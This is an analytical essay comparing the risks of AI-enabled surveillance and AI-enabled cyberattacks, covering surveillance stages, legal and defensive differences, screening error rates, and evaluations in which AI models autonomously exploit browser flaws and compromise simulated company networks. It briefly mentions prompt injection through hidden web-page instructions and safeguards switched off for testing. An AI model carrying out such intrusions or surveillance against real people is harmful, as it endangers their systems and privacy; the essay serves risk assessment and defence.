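# How the risks of AI-enabled surveillance and AI-enabled cyberattacks differ, and how well safety research covers them

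## What counts as AI-enabled surveillance and AI-enabled cyberattack

AI-enabled surveillance is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to collect, link or interpret information about people in order to identify, track, profile or score them. An AI-enabled cyberattack is an unauthorised intrusion into computer systems, or a disruption of them, in which AI does or speeds up part of the work. In both cases people use AI against other people, which distinguishes these harms from accidents and from harms caused by AI systems that escape their makers' control. Both practices existed before chatbots but have changed with the spread of language models. These programs learn from very large amounts of text and can then process and write text and computer code.

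The claim examined here is that these two kinds of misuse pose different risks, and that AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI from causing serious harm, addresses both poorly.

Under these definitions, breaking into a network is a cyberattack only if it is done without the owner's permission, so a company that pays a specialist to test its own network this way has not been attacked. Surveillance counts as surveillance even when it is permitted, and much of it is legal. US government agencies, for example, buy records of people's movements without a warrant from data brokers, companies that gather and sell personal information. The Department of Defense does not count these purchases as mass domestic surveillance, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026), which argues that the label should depend on what the government collects and analyses, regardless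 of how it obtained the data. A definition limited to illegal surveillance would settle that dispute in the government's favour without any look at the evidence, so the broader definition is more useful.

### The stages of surveillance

In surveillance, somebody collects data, links it to a particular person, interprets it and acts on the result. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) reports a case that involved all four steps. Lao Duan, a Chinese man who had lost his job and could not repay a series of loans, was already on a blacklist when he visited Beijing. The city's system recognised his face at a major intersection and displayed it on a large electronic billboard with his name, his citizen number and a message that he was untrustworthy.

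Collection needs the least AI. Phones, apps and cameras gather most of the data as a by-product of ordinary life, and businesses have formed around it. EPIC, a US privacy group, describes companies that sell surveillance as a service by scanning images online, scraping social media posts and following cars with number-plate readers. Just Security, citing a 2020 report by the news site Motherboard, notes that US Special Operations Command bought location data that came from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.

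Older machine learning, meaning software that learns from examples to sort and match, made its biggest difference at the linking stage. A face recognition program measures a face and compares the measurements with those of faces already on file. A number-plate reader converts a picture of a car's plate into text that can be looked up in a database. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023), a study of reported incidents, lists what this automation added: identification of many people at once, almost in real time, and in physical places. Identification in physical places was the most common, with 73 of 124 incidents in settings such as public places, shops and classrooms.

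US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used FALCON-SA, a product of the data-analysis company Palantir, to link records across government and commercial databases when they shared a name, telephone number or other identifier. Even without a shared identifier, language models can use the content and style of a person's writing to link an anonymous or pseudonymous account to a real name. Researchers call this deanonymisation and, as with face recognition, measure it by precision and recall. Precision is the share of identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of all true targets that the system finds. If a tool names ten people, all correctly, but there were a thousand to find, its precision is 100% and its recall is 1%.

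Interpretation was for a long time the stage that needed the most human labour, although machines could already interpret some data arranged in tables. Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, cite SKYNET, a US National Security Agency programme that took metadata (records of who contacted whom, and when) from 55 million people and estimated each person's probability of a link to terrorism. The content of conversations was much harder for machines to interpret. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, distinguishes surveillance from spying: a private detective hired for surveillance reports where you went, whom you talked to and what you bought, while one hired to spy bugs your home and reports what you said. Schneier argues that the need for human labour always limited mass spying and that AI is about to remove that limit, since a language model can summarise an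 hour-long meeting in a page or sort millions of conversations by topic. The definition of surveillance given at the start covers both kinds of work.

Earlier tools also needed an analyst to sort information into categories first. Language models can extract facts directly from unsorted reports, transcripts and posts, and infer things the text never states, such as the writer's politics. An analyst can also name a trait and search the data for everyone who seems to share it. The techniques behind chatbots are also making video surveillance software more powerful. This software describes what a camera sees and stores the description in a searchable database. The ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation, points out that nobody will pay officers to stand watch where almost nothing ever happens, but software can monitor those places.

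Language models can also help build surveillance systems. Hussain and Vincent sort the surveillance help that a chatbot might give into seven categories, including profiling a named person, planning a camera network, and writing the code for a monitoring tool.

The last stage is action, where a wrong inference about someone leads to a refused immigration benefit, a place on a watchlist, extra questions at the border or a visit from the police. A human often makes the decision, but this is a weaker protection than it sounds because officials tend to presume that the machine is right. Just Security adds that an analyst may reasonably fear more blame for ignoring a true warning than for acting on a false one.

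States run the largest surveillance systems. China has over 600 million surveillance cameras, and the US Department of Homeland Security uses face recognition and social media monitoring to keep track of immigrants, journalists and protesters, according to Schneier on Security. Police forces use much the same tools over smaller areas. Employers monitor their staff's messages and vehicles. Data brokers rarely act against anyone themselves, but they supply data to those who do. Stalkers and abusive partners operate at the smallest scale, since they want to find or follow one person.

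### The stages of a cyberattack

Attackers also work in stages. They choose and research a target, find a flaw, use it to get in, move through the network towards what they want, and then steal, lock or destroy it. A flaw that an attacker can use is a vulnerability, and the working code or method that uses it is an exploit. If the software's maker does not know about the vulnerability, it is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Attackers can also get in by tricking a person, for example with a phishing message that gets an employee to hand over a password.

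*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) divides the same process more finely, into seven stages taken from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The team, at Google DeepMind, reviewed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat analysts, and found examples from the start of the process to the end. Some users researched a target's infrastructure. Others wanted help with malicious scripts or more persuasive fraudulent emails, and some who were already inside a target's systems wanted to find the sensitive documents in a large store of data.

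Which stages of an attack AI helps with matters more than how many. Finding a zero-day can take experts months, and the effort required for such work has kept complex attacks in the hands of well-funded groups. Rodriguez and colleagues call a stage that holds attackers up a bottleneck, and they think the main risk of advanced AI is that it can make bottlenecks easy to get past. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) identifies discovering vulnerabilities, which is one such bottleneck, and writing malicious code as the tasks at which AI is particularly good.

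The actors range from government hackers to lone individuals. Security specialists call the most capable groups advanced persistent threats. Many of these groups work for states, and they can take their time. Criminal groups mostly want money, often through ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Lone attackers have the least skill and the fewest resources, but they can now buy ready-made AI tools on underground markets. AI systems can also be targets, as when an attacker hides instructions in a web page that a chatbot will process. Such an attack counts as an AI-enabled cyberattack only if AI also helps to carry it out.

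### Where the two overlap

Some acts belong to both categories. A stalker who breaks into a phone to track its owner has committed a cyberattack for the sake of surveillance. Hussain and Vincent mention a reported campaign in which attackers used an AI coding tool to breach Mexican government systems and take data on over 100 million people, which could be used for surveillance for years. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) notes that governments could use deanonymization to unmask dissidents, and that attackers could use it to profile many targets at once and write each a convincing scam. In the second case, surveillance is the first stage of an attack. The two categories are still worth separating because most cases clearly belong to one of them, and for the rest it is usually possible to tell which part of the act did the damage.

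### An early list that had both

In December 2021, DeepMind published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues), which sorts 21 risks from language models into six areas. One area, malicious use, contains four risks: disinformation, fraud, help with code for cyberattacks and weapons, and "illegitimate surveillance and censorship".

Weidinger and colleagues labelled both AI-enabled surveillance and AI-enabled cyberattacks "anticipated", meaning that nobody had yet established how likely the harm was. Coding assistants at the time still needed humans to correct their output, but they warned that later ones might write malware with less and less correction. For surveillance, their concern was that language models could replace human labour. Sifting mass surveillance data had once taken millions of analysts, whereas a language model could learn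 from a handful of examples to recognise a given type of text, including political dissent. They also noted that people who expect surveillance censor themselves, so some of the harm occurs before anyone acts on the data.

Surveillance was not an obvious inclusion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, had considered harms that rely on generating text, such as misinformation, spam and phishing. Surveillance becomes an apparent risk once one considers that a language model can also read text. The DeepMind group published a revised version of its catalogue in 2022. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that merges many such lists, used that version as the starting point for its own categories, partly because it and its related papers were among the most cited.

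### Six questions, and the terms for answering them

A risk profile covers six questions: who can cause a harm, who can suffer it, how much it costs to cause, how widely it can spread, how visible it is, and what can prevent or undo it.

1. Who acts? A ministry, a criminal gang and a jealous former partner have different means and different things to lose.
2. Against whom? The target may be one named person, an organisation, or everybody who walks past a camera.
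3. What limits them? It could be skill, money, labour, access to data, the law or the fear of getting caught.
4. What is the harm? A ransom payment is easy to count. Opinions that people keep to themselves are not.
5. Who notices? Sometimes the victim does, sometimes a security firm or the company whose AI the attacker used, and sometimes nobody.
6. What can stop it or undo it? The means include a software patch, a blocked account, a court order and the deletion of a database, and some harms have no remedy at all.

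The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk more briefly, as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Two risks could match on both and still call for different responses, so this definition is not enough to compare them. The questions have precedents. The GPT-3 paper covered possible applications, the people who might pursue them and their incentives. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends in its report on AI cyber risk that companies write scenarios that specify the type of attacker, a weakness, a technique and an estimated impact. Neither scheme includes a category for who would notice the harm.

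Uplift is how much more a person or group can do with an AI system than with the tools they had before. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish two forms. Capability uplift lets people do what they could not do at all, as when a novice manages an attack that used to take an expert. Throughput uplift lets people do more of what they already could, and faster, as when an agency that could always read one suspect's letters can now process everyone's.

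Many of these skills are dual use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Defenders look for vulnerabilities to repair them, and Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical one in a widely used database engine. Summarising documents is an even more ordinary task. Dual use complicates safeguards, which are measures that stop or limit misuse of a model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, screen conversations with classifiers (separate models or probes that block content they classify as harmful), ban accounts and restrict who gets access. Many of these measures fail with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because its developer can no longer see or block what people do with it.

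Most of the public evidence comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, usually with its safeguards off. For cyberattacks, the test may take place in a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack from start to finish. Developers publish the results in a system card, a report on tests and safeguards that accompanies a new model. Many also have a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory.

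Safety work does not cover the two risks equally explicitly. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Hussain and Vincent report that HarmBench and AgentHarm, two established sets of tests for harmful behaviour, do not treat surveillance as a separate area, although a newer set, SocialHarmBench, makes it one of seven. "Poorly addressed" in the claim could therefore mean either that researchers have hardly studied a risk or that they have studied it at length without finding protections that work.

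## Theory: why the two risks might differ

The risks of AI-enabled surveillance and AI-enabled cyberattacks might differ for four reasons. The two may differ in how much a shortage of labour limits them, whether the law permits them, whether a technical fix can protect their victims, and whether the victims find out. Closer examination does not support all of these differences, and most are less clear for spyware.

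### Labour

Following someone in secret used to take a team. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates the cost to US federal agents of tracking one car. Five agents in five cars cost $275 an hour, or $184,800 over 28 days. A GPS tracker costs $240 for the same period, about 36 cents an hour, because agents only have to install and remove it. The 28 days come from *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the police had carried out a search by tracking a suspect this way. Justice Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Bankston and Soltani propose, as a rule of thumb for the courts, that when a new technique makes surveillance ten times cheaper, the law should replace the practical protection that has been lost.

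Their figures leave out the cost of going through the data afterwards. Schneier's distinction between surveillance (of what people do) and spying (on what they say) matters for that cost. According to Schneier on Security's *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023), the internet has already made surveillance a mass activity. Whoever holds the records can search them later, for example for every red sedan that used a certain road last month, without having had a suspect at the time. Spying lagged behind because a government that had hacked a phone still needed someone to sort through the conversations, and keyword censorship was crude and easy to get around. Once a language model does the sorting, a government can ask who is planning to attend a protest and get the names of people it never suspected.

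However, the need for human labour also limited cyberattacks. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that there are far more vulnerable companies than trained attackers, partly because well-paid software jobs compete for the same skills. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, add that criminals have had to choose between attacking millions of people in the same crude way and studying one rich target closely. In their simple model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers have mostly ignored small programs.

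Language models can lower the cost of finding simple flaws. They can also raise the profit per victim by searching each person's files for whatever that person would pay most to keep private. Carlini and colleagues tried this on half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. Searching them for passwords and card numbers with the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, which is less than a dollar per employee. A model also discovered, without human help, that an executive was having an affair with a colleague.

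Automating interpretation removes a limit on both surveillance and cyberattacks, but different groups benefit. Judging by the models of early 2025, Carlini and colleagues expected profit-seeking criminals to gain the most from AI-enabled cyberattacks, because governments that attempt sophisticated attacks already had the staff for them. In surveillance, whoever already holds the most data gains the most, and this is usually a state or a large company.

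Surveillance also still requires some human labour, because knowing about a planned protest doesn't prevent it. Someone still has to visit people in person. Chinese cities employ "grid workers" to monitor households and settle disputes, but these workers can skip patrols or file false reports. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) uses 51,611 government procurement contracts to study how cities deal with this problem. The cities monitor the grid workers too, using phones that report their location and require live photos from each patrol. A cyberattacker has less need for such staff, because the software that breaks into a computer can also copy or lock its files.

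### Legal authority

Someone who breaks into a company's network risks prison. Murphy and Stone think this risk deters more attacks than one would expect from weighing profit against loss. Investigators have often identified attackers by human habits, such as reusing the same malware, and police have arrested people behind some of the most damaging attacks. An attack that AI plans and codes might show fewer of these habits, which would weaken the deterrent.

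Much surveillance carries no such risk, because the body that orders it is also the one that would police it. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues describe a "security exception" in democracies, whose governments have a history of setting aside ordinary rights when they think security is at stake. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the UK's bulk interception of communications in 2018, but by then the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 had given bulk collection a new legal basis. The paper also lists secret risk scores, including a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud and a US programme for air travellers, and reports that legislators learned of such systems only through leaks.

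*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) treats authoritarianism as a set of practices that can occur under any government. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* calls one of these practices "symbolic safeguards", which are accountability procedures that nobody really enforces. Courts sometimes rule against the state. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes the case of Nikolay Glukhin, whom the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified after he demonstrated alone in 2019. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that mass face recognition without strict legal safeguards had violated his right to privacy, but Russia had stopped recognising the court in 2022.

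Governments also order break-ins, which is a counterexample to the argument from authority. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, is spyware that can take over a phone without its owner touching anything. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) links the jailing of activists and the killing of journalists with the supply of such tools to authoritarian governments. A government's police are unlikely to arrest its own hackers. Surveillance can also lack legal authority, as when a stalker tracks a former partner. Who is acting matters more than which technique they use, so the argument works best as a comparison of state surveillance with criminal hacking.

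### Defence

When a software maker repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the patch is protected from it. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, so the defender has to find them all. But a program that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws. Murphy and Stone use these two facts to explain a 2019 result from Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe on what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds some at random. If each finds 10, the defender has probably missed nine of the attacker's 10. If each finds 50, about 25 of the attacker's still work. If each finds 95, about five still work, and if each finds all 100, none do. Extra investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Real programs do change, however, and new code, including patches, can introduce new flaws.

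*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a game in which the defender decides how much to spend on finding and repairing flaws, and the attacker then responds. The defender does best to spend enough to deter the attack altogether if either finding or repairing flaws is cheap enough relative to the loss an attack would cause. AI that lowers either cost could therefore make deterrence the best choice for more defenders.

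*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives a less hopeful account, in which attackers aim their own AI at whatever defences they meet, so each further unit of defensive spending achieves less. Defenders can offset this by combining warning signals. If they could combine all of them, attackers would no longer benefit from having so many systems to choose from, but the signals are spread across many organisations.

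Many organisations don't manage basic security. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that there is no standard way to check the quality of AI tools. This slows adoption by defenders in critical sectors, but not by attackers. Even so, a fix is available to organisations that are willing and able to use it.

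Software defenders can respond to new attacks, but people who alter their photos to avoid face recognition can't. Fawkes and LowKey are programs that alter photos slightly before people post them, so that a face recognition system trained on the altered photos will fail to recognise the person later. Fawkes has had more than 500,000 downloads. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit and Hong, 2021) tested both programs and concluded that they give a false sense of security. Once someone has copied a photo from the web, its owner can't alter that copy, so the original alteration has to fool every recognition model that anyone builds afterwards. Whoever copied the photo can wait for a better model.

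The Illinois General Assembly made a similar point in the findings of its biometric privacy law. People can change a social security number after a leak, but they can't change their biology and so have "no recourse". Old writing has the same weakness, because someone who fears deanonymisation can change how they write in future but can't change posts that other people have already saved.

The main defences left are rules. Schneier on Security recommends banning face recognition and limiting how long anyone may keep data. Such rules work against a shop or a data broker but are much weaker against a government that can exempt itself, so a person facing state surveillance may have no technical or legal defence.

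### Visibility

Ransomware attackers have to reveal the attack, since a victim who doesn't know about it won't pay. Quieter intrusions can still leave traces that specialists can find. People seldom learn, by contrast, that someone has profiled them. For example, India's Central Monitoring System lets the government tap communications without going through the service provider, and Barez and colleagues note that citizens therefore can't know when it has accessed their data. They write that such harms stay hidden until a whistleblower or a lawsuit forces disclosure.

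Self-censorship is also hard to see because it consists of things that people don't do. Schneier on Security, drawing on Jon Penney's book *Chilling Effects*, gives the examples of same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana. Both were once illegal and widely thought immoral. Public opinion changed before the law did, partly because some people broke the rules and others saw the results. Under complete surveillance, people might never have broken those rules, and nobody can count the social changes that didn't happen.

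Surveillance can chill speech only if the public knows it exists, even if nobody knows whose messages the authorities are reading. Anastasopoulos and Lian refer to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe any inmate, so that the inmates behaved because they might be watched. The effect may also wear off. Drawing on two pilot projects in China, Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that people comply less as they get used to being watched and revise their estimate of the risk.

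Some intrusions are just as hard for the victim to notice. According to *Experience Report on the Challenges and Opportunities in Securing Smartphones* (2022), the Pegasus spyware neither slows a phone down nor drains its battery. But Apple looks for signs of such attacks and warns its customers. By November 2026, it had warned victims in 99 countries, according to a news report listed by Access Now, a digital rights group. Apple has a commercial reason to send these warnings, whereas the operator of a camera network has no similar reason to tell people it has matched their faces.

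### Screening ten million people

Surveillance and cyberattacks also differ in whom their errors harm. A surveillance system might screen ten million people for 1,000 targets, detecting 90% of the targets and wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would find 900 targets but also flag about 10,000 other people, so only about 8% of the people it flags would be targets. In face recognition, the 90% is called recall and the 8% is called precision.

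The operator can move the threshold at which the system flags someone. These illustrative settings show what that does:

| Threshold | Targets found | Targets missed | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (50% detection, 0.01% false positives) | 500 | 500 | about 1,000 | 33% |
| Middle (90% detection, 0.1% false positives) | 900 | 100 | about 10,000 | 8% |
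| Loose (99% detection, 1% false positives) | 990 | 10 | about 100,000 | 1% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian, writing in the *Journal of Democracy*, call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A loose threshold catches innocent people, who resent it, and overwhelms the security services with false alarms, while a strict one lets real opponents organise undetected. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect rulers to swing between the two, citing China's abrupt retreat from its covid restrictions in December 2022 as an example. The example is imperfect because people were protesting against lockdowns in general as well as against wrong classifications.

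They also argue that better AI won't solve the problem, partly because no amount of computing power changes the arithmetic of rare events. This goes too far, because the people flagged can be checked again. Screening at the middle setting raises the share of targets from one in 10,000 people to one in 12 of those flagged. If an officer spent a working day on each flag, 44 officers could clear the list in about a year. A language model could also do a second check. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, 810 targets and about 10 innocent people would remain flagged. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since if one program mistakes someone's jokes for sedition, another probably will too.

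Their other two reasons are stronger. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and local officials distort the data that goes into it, hiding unrest or exaggerating threats depending on what their superiors want. Anastasopoulos and Lian concede that AI is good at recognising people the state already suspects, so the dilemma applies to the search for unknown opponents.

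A repressive state may not mind the false positives, however. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2006), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, model a dictator who will fall if the share of enemies in the population stays above a threshold *θ*. The share of enemies is *α*, and the secret police label each person correctly with probability *ρ*. Of the people labelled enemies, the share who really are enemies is

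*P = ρα / (ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α))*

which is the same calculation as the 8% above. To survive, the dictator must remove a share *(α − θ) / (P − θ)* of the population. Suppose that 10% of people are enemies and that the regime can live with 5%. If the police are right 90% of the time, half of the people they label are harmless, and the dictator has to remove 11% of the population, which is more than all the enemies put together. At 99% accuracy the figure falls below 6%, and about one in 12 of those removed is harmless. A dictator with poor information therefore knowingly punishes innocent people. Better information reduces their number, but in this model it also makes repression more attractive compared with holding elections.

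The two accounts disagree about backlash. In the model of Gregory and colleagues, arresting a harmless person never turns that person's friends into enemies of the regime, while Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this backlash as the main drawback. Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, offers some evidence that the backlash may be smaller than they think. In a survey experiment with over 500 Chinese students, digital surveillance damaged trust and the regime's legitimacy less than human informers did. But the experiment tested reactions to being watched, and being wrongly punished could provoke a much stronger reaction. Other theorists expect rulers to gain on balance. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* predicts that digital surveillance will help dictators identify their real opponents, so that they can punish them and spend less on keeping everyone else content. Dragu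 and Lupu (2023), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, take into account that technology also helps people organise, and still find that it may strengthen authoritarian control. These predictions don't settle whether surveillance has suppressed protest in practice.

Officials sometimes want false positives. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a 2022 case in which customers of failing rural banks in Henan tried to travel to a protest, and local officials reportedly turned their covid health codes red to bar them from travelling. Each red code was an error as a health measure, but it did what the officials wanted. If officials want to spread fear, some unpredictable mistakes may even help.

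Mistakes matter less in cyberattacks than in surveillance. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of attempted exploits fail because a model reported a flaw that didn't exist, the attacker loses 10% of the value and carries on. These failures do little harm to outsiders, but a surveillance system's false positives can get innocent people arrested. Lawfare attributes wrongful arrests in the US to police forces' use of face recognition.

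### Spyware and stolen data

Spyware is the strongest argument against sharply separating the two risks, because it is an intrusion carried out for surveillance. *The Upstream Blind Spot*, a paper on Pegasus for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, argues that assessments of dual-use AI concentrate on the algorithms that analyse data and overlook the systems that obtain it. Pegasus extracts data covertly and automatically, which determines what data is available for later analysis. The paper also argues that private spyware markets spread responsibility over so many companies and agencies that oversight becomes difficult. For example, American investors now own Pegasus, according to Tech Policy Press' *Washington's Pegasus Spyware Problem*, although the US Commerce Department lists it as a national security threat.

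A country can suffer both harms at once. Rozen reports the view that Poland's use of Pegasus violated people's privacy and endangered the country's security, because the authorities relied on a commercial tool that they didn't fully control. Surveillance can also help intruders. In October 2026 the research group Citizen Lab described how someone had infected devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera by delivering spyware through targeted advertisements. The spyware company got in by using the advertising industry's tools for singling people out.

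Espionage is also surveillance when it is carried out by breaking into computer systems, and data taken in ordinary thefts, such as the breach of Mexican government systems, can later be used for surveillance. This weakens the argument from defence, because a patch prevents the next theft but can't recover messages and medical records already stolen, and people can't change that information any more than they can change their faces.

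Separating the stages of an operation is therefore more useful than classifying the whole operation as one risk or the other. Gaining access depends on flaws that someone can repair, while using the information depends on being able to interpret it cheaply, which no patch can prevent. The two stages may also involve different people and tools. If a government breaks into phones with conventional spyware and then has a language model read the messages, the break-in is not an AI-enabled cyberattack under the definition used here, but the reading is AI-enabled surveillance. A test of whether the model can hack would not detect this use, and the model's developer might see only a request to summarise some text.

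## Tests of what AI can do in cyberattacks

Evaluators test a model's hacking ability at several scales. The smallest tests are puzzles that contain a single security flaw. Larger ones use real programs, such as web browsers, and the largest use cyber ranges that simulate a company's whole network. The evaluators give the model a goal and some tools. It then works alone, running a command and using the result to choose the next one, until it reaches the goal or runs out of time or money. Success is usually easy to check, because evaluators can see whether the model got its code to run on the target. They often switch off the model's safeguards first, since they can't measure its ability if it refuses.

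### Puzzles and exploits

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the player breaks into a small system to retrieve hidden text, called the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gives new models expert-level puzzles of this type. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on them, according to the news site gentic.news, up from 52.4% for GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 68.6%.

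GPT-5.5's slight lead over Mythos Preview in these scores is misleading. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that many early comparisons of the two used benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) on which both models were already close to the maximum score, which left little room for a difference to appear. Two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, later showed that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Some of the people who had called Mythos Preview overhyped were also talking about an earlier version of the model.

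ExploitBench uses real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to the security company MindFort, the benchmark has 20 serious flaws from 13 releases of Chrome, and the model has to run code of its choice on real copies of the browser. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, scored 100%. But *GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the software company noze, reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym.

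The model may have done better on the older flaws because its training data included public write-ups of them. The newer flaws may also be harder. But memorisation can't fully explain the model's abilities. MindFort reports that in pre-release testing, GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days and combined them into one attack, and that OpenAI told the software's maintainers. Nobody had published those flaws, so the model can't have learned them from a write-up.

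A score of 39% is also more worrying than it looks. Attackers most want flaws from the last three months, because many organisations haven't yet patched them. Attackers can also try more than once, though the average score doesn't show how much that would help. If the model had a 39% chance against every flaw, three independent attempts would succeed 77% of the time. If it instead always succeeded against 39% of the flaws and never against the rest, more attempts would add nothing.

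Anthropic's models have improved on the same benchmarks. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are one underlying model sold in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. In the system card for the previous version, 5.1, Anthropic describes the pair as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model, on almost every cyber test in the card, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and one based on Firefox 147.

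Another test in the card uses programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that checks open-source software for flaws, and scores finding a flaw separately from exploiting it. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 found flaws at nearly the same rate as Mythos 5, the version before 5.1, but was well behind at turning them into working exploits. Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate, because it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks.

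This matters for the dual-use problem because defenders mostly need to find flaws, while attackers also need to exploit them. A developer that could make a model better at finding flaws without making it better at exploiting them would help defenders more than attackers. The OSS-Fuzz result suggests that this is at least partly possible, but it comes from the developer's own test. Also, gentic.news reports a warning from AISI that hacking ability is emerging from general improvements in AI. If so, leaving offensive tasks out of the training may only delay a model's ability to exploit flaws.

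### Whole networks

A real attack is a chain of tasks, and the attacker has to complete all of them. AISI's range The Last Ones, which simulates a small and weakly defended company network, has 32 steps. Suppose that a model completes each step with probability *p* and can't recover from a failure. It then finishes the attack with probability

*p*³²

which is 19% if *p* is 95%, 52% if *p* is 98% and 72% if *p* is 99%. Real models can often go back and try something else, so the formula is too pessimistic. But it shows how a small gain in reliability at each step could produce a large gain in completed attacks, and this may be one reason why results on ranges have changed so quickly.

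In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results of the first tests on it, which the table shows alongside the earlier results.

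| Range | What it simulates | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Same | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 (accounts differ) |
| The Last Ones | Same | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Company with strong security | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
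| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Each model made only a small number of attempts. If two equally capable models each succeeded a little under half the time, their results would differ by three or more successes out of ten in about a quarter of comparisons, so the gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. Even a model that succeeded in all 12 of its attempts could have a true success rate as low as 78%. But chance can't explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, and the two Astra models, which succeeded every time.

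Zero Energy is more demanding than the earlier ranges partly because nobody deliberately built in a way to attack it. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of its protections, including a separate workstation for the most powerful accounts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each computer that looks for malicious activity. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's systems. AISI gave them no guidance beyond this objective.

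AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not observed this behaviour in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

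Carlini and colleagues argue that the high cost of attacks has protected small targets. At $168 per network, many small companies could become worth attacking. But that figure covers only the use of the model. A criminal would also have to get a model this capable without its safeguards, and pay for failed attacks.

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real network with the same protections. No person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines meant to block access, so they skipped part of the attack that AISI had meant to test.

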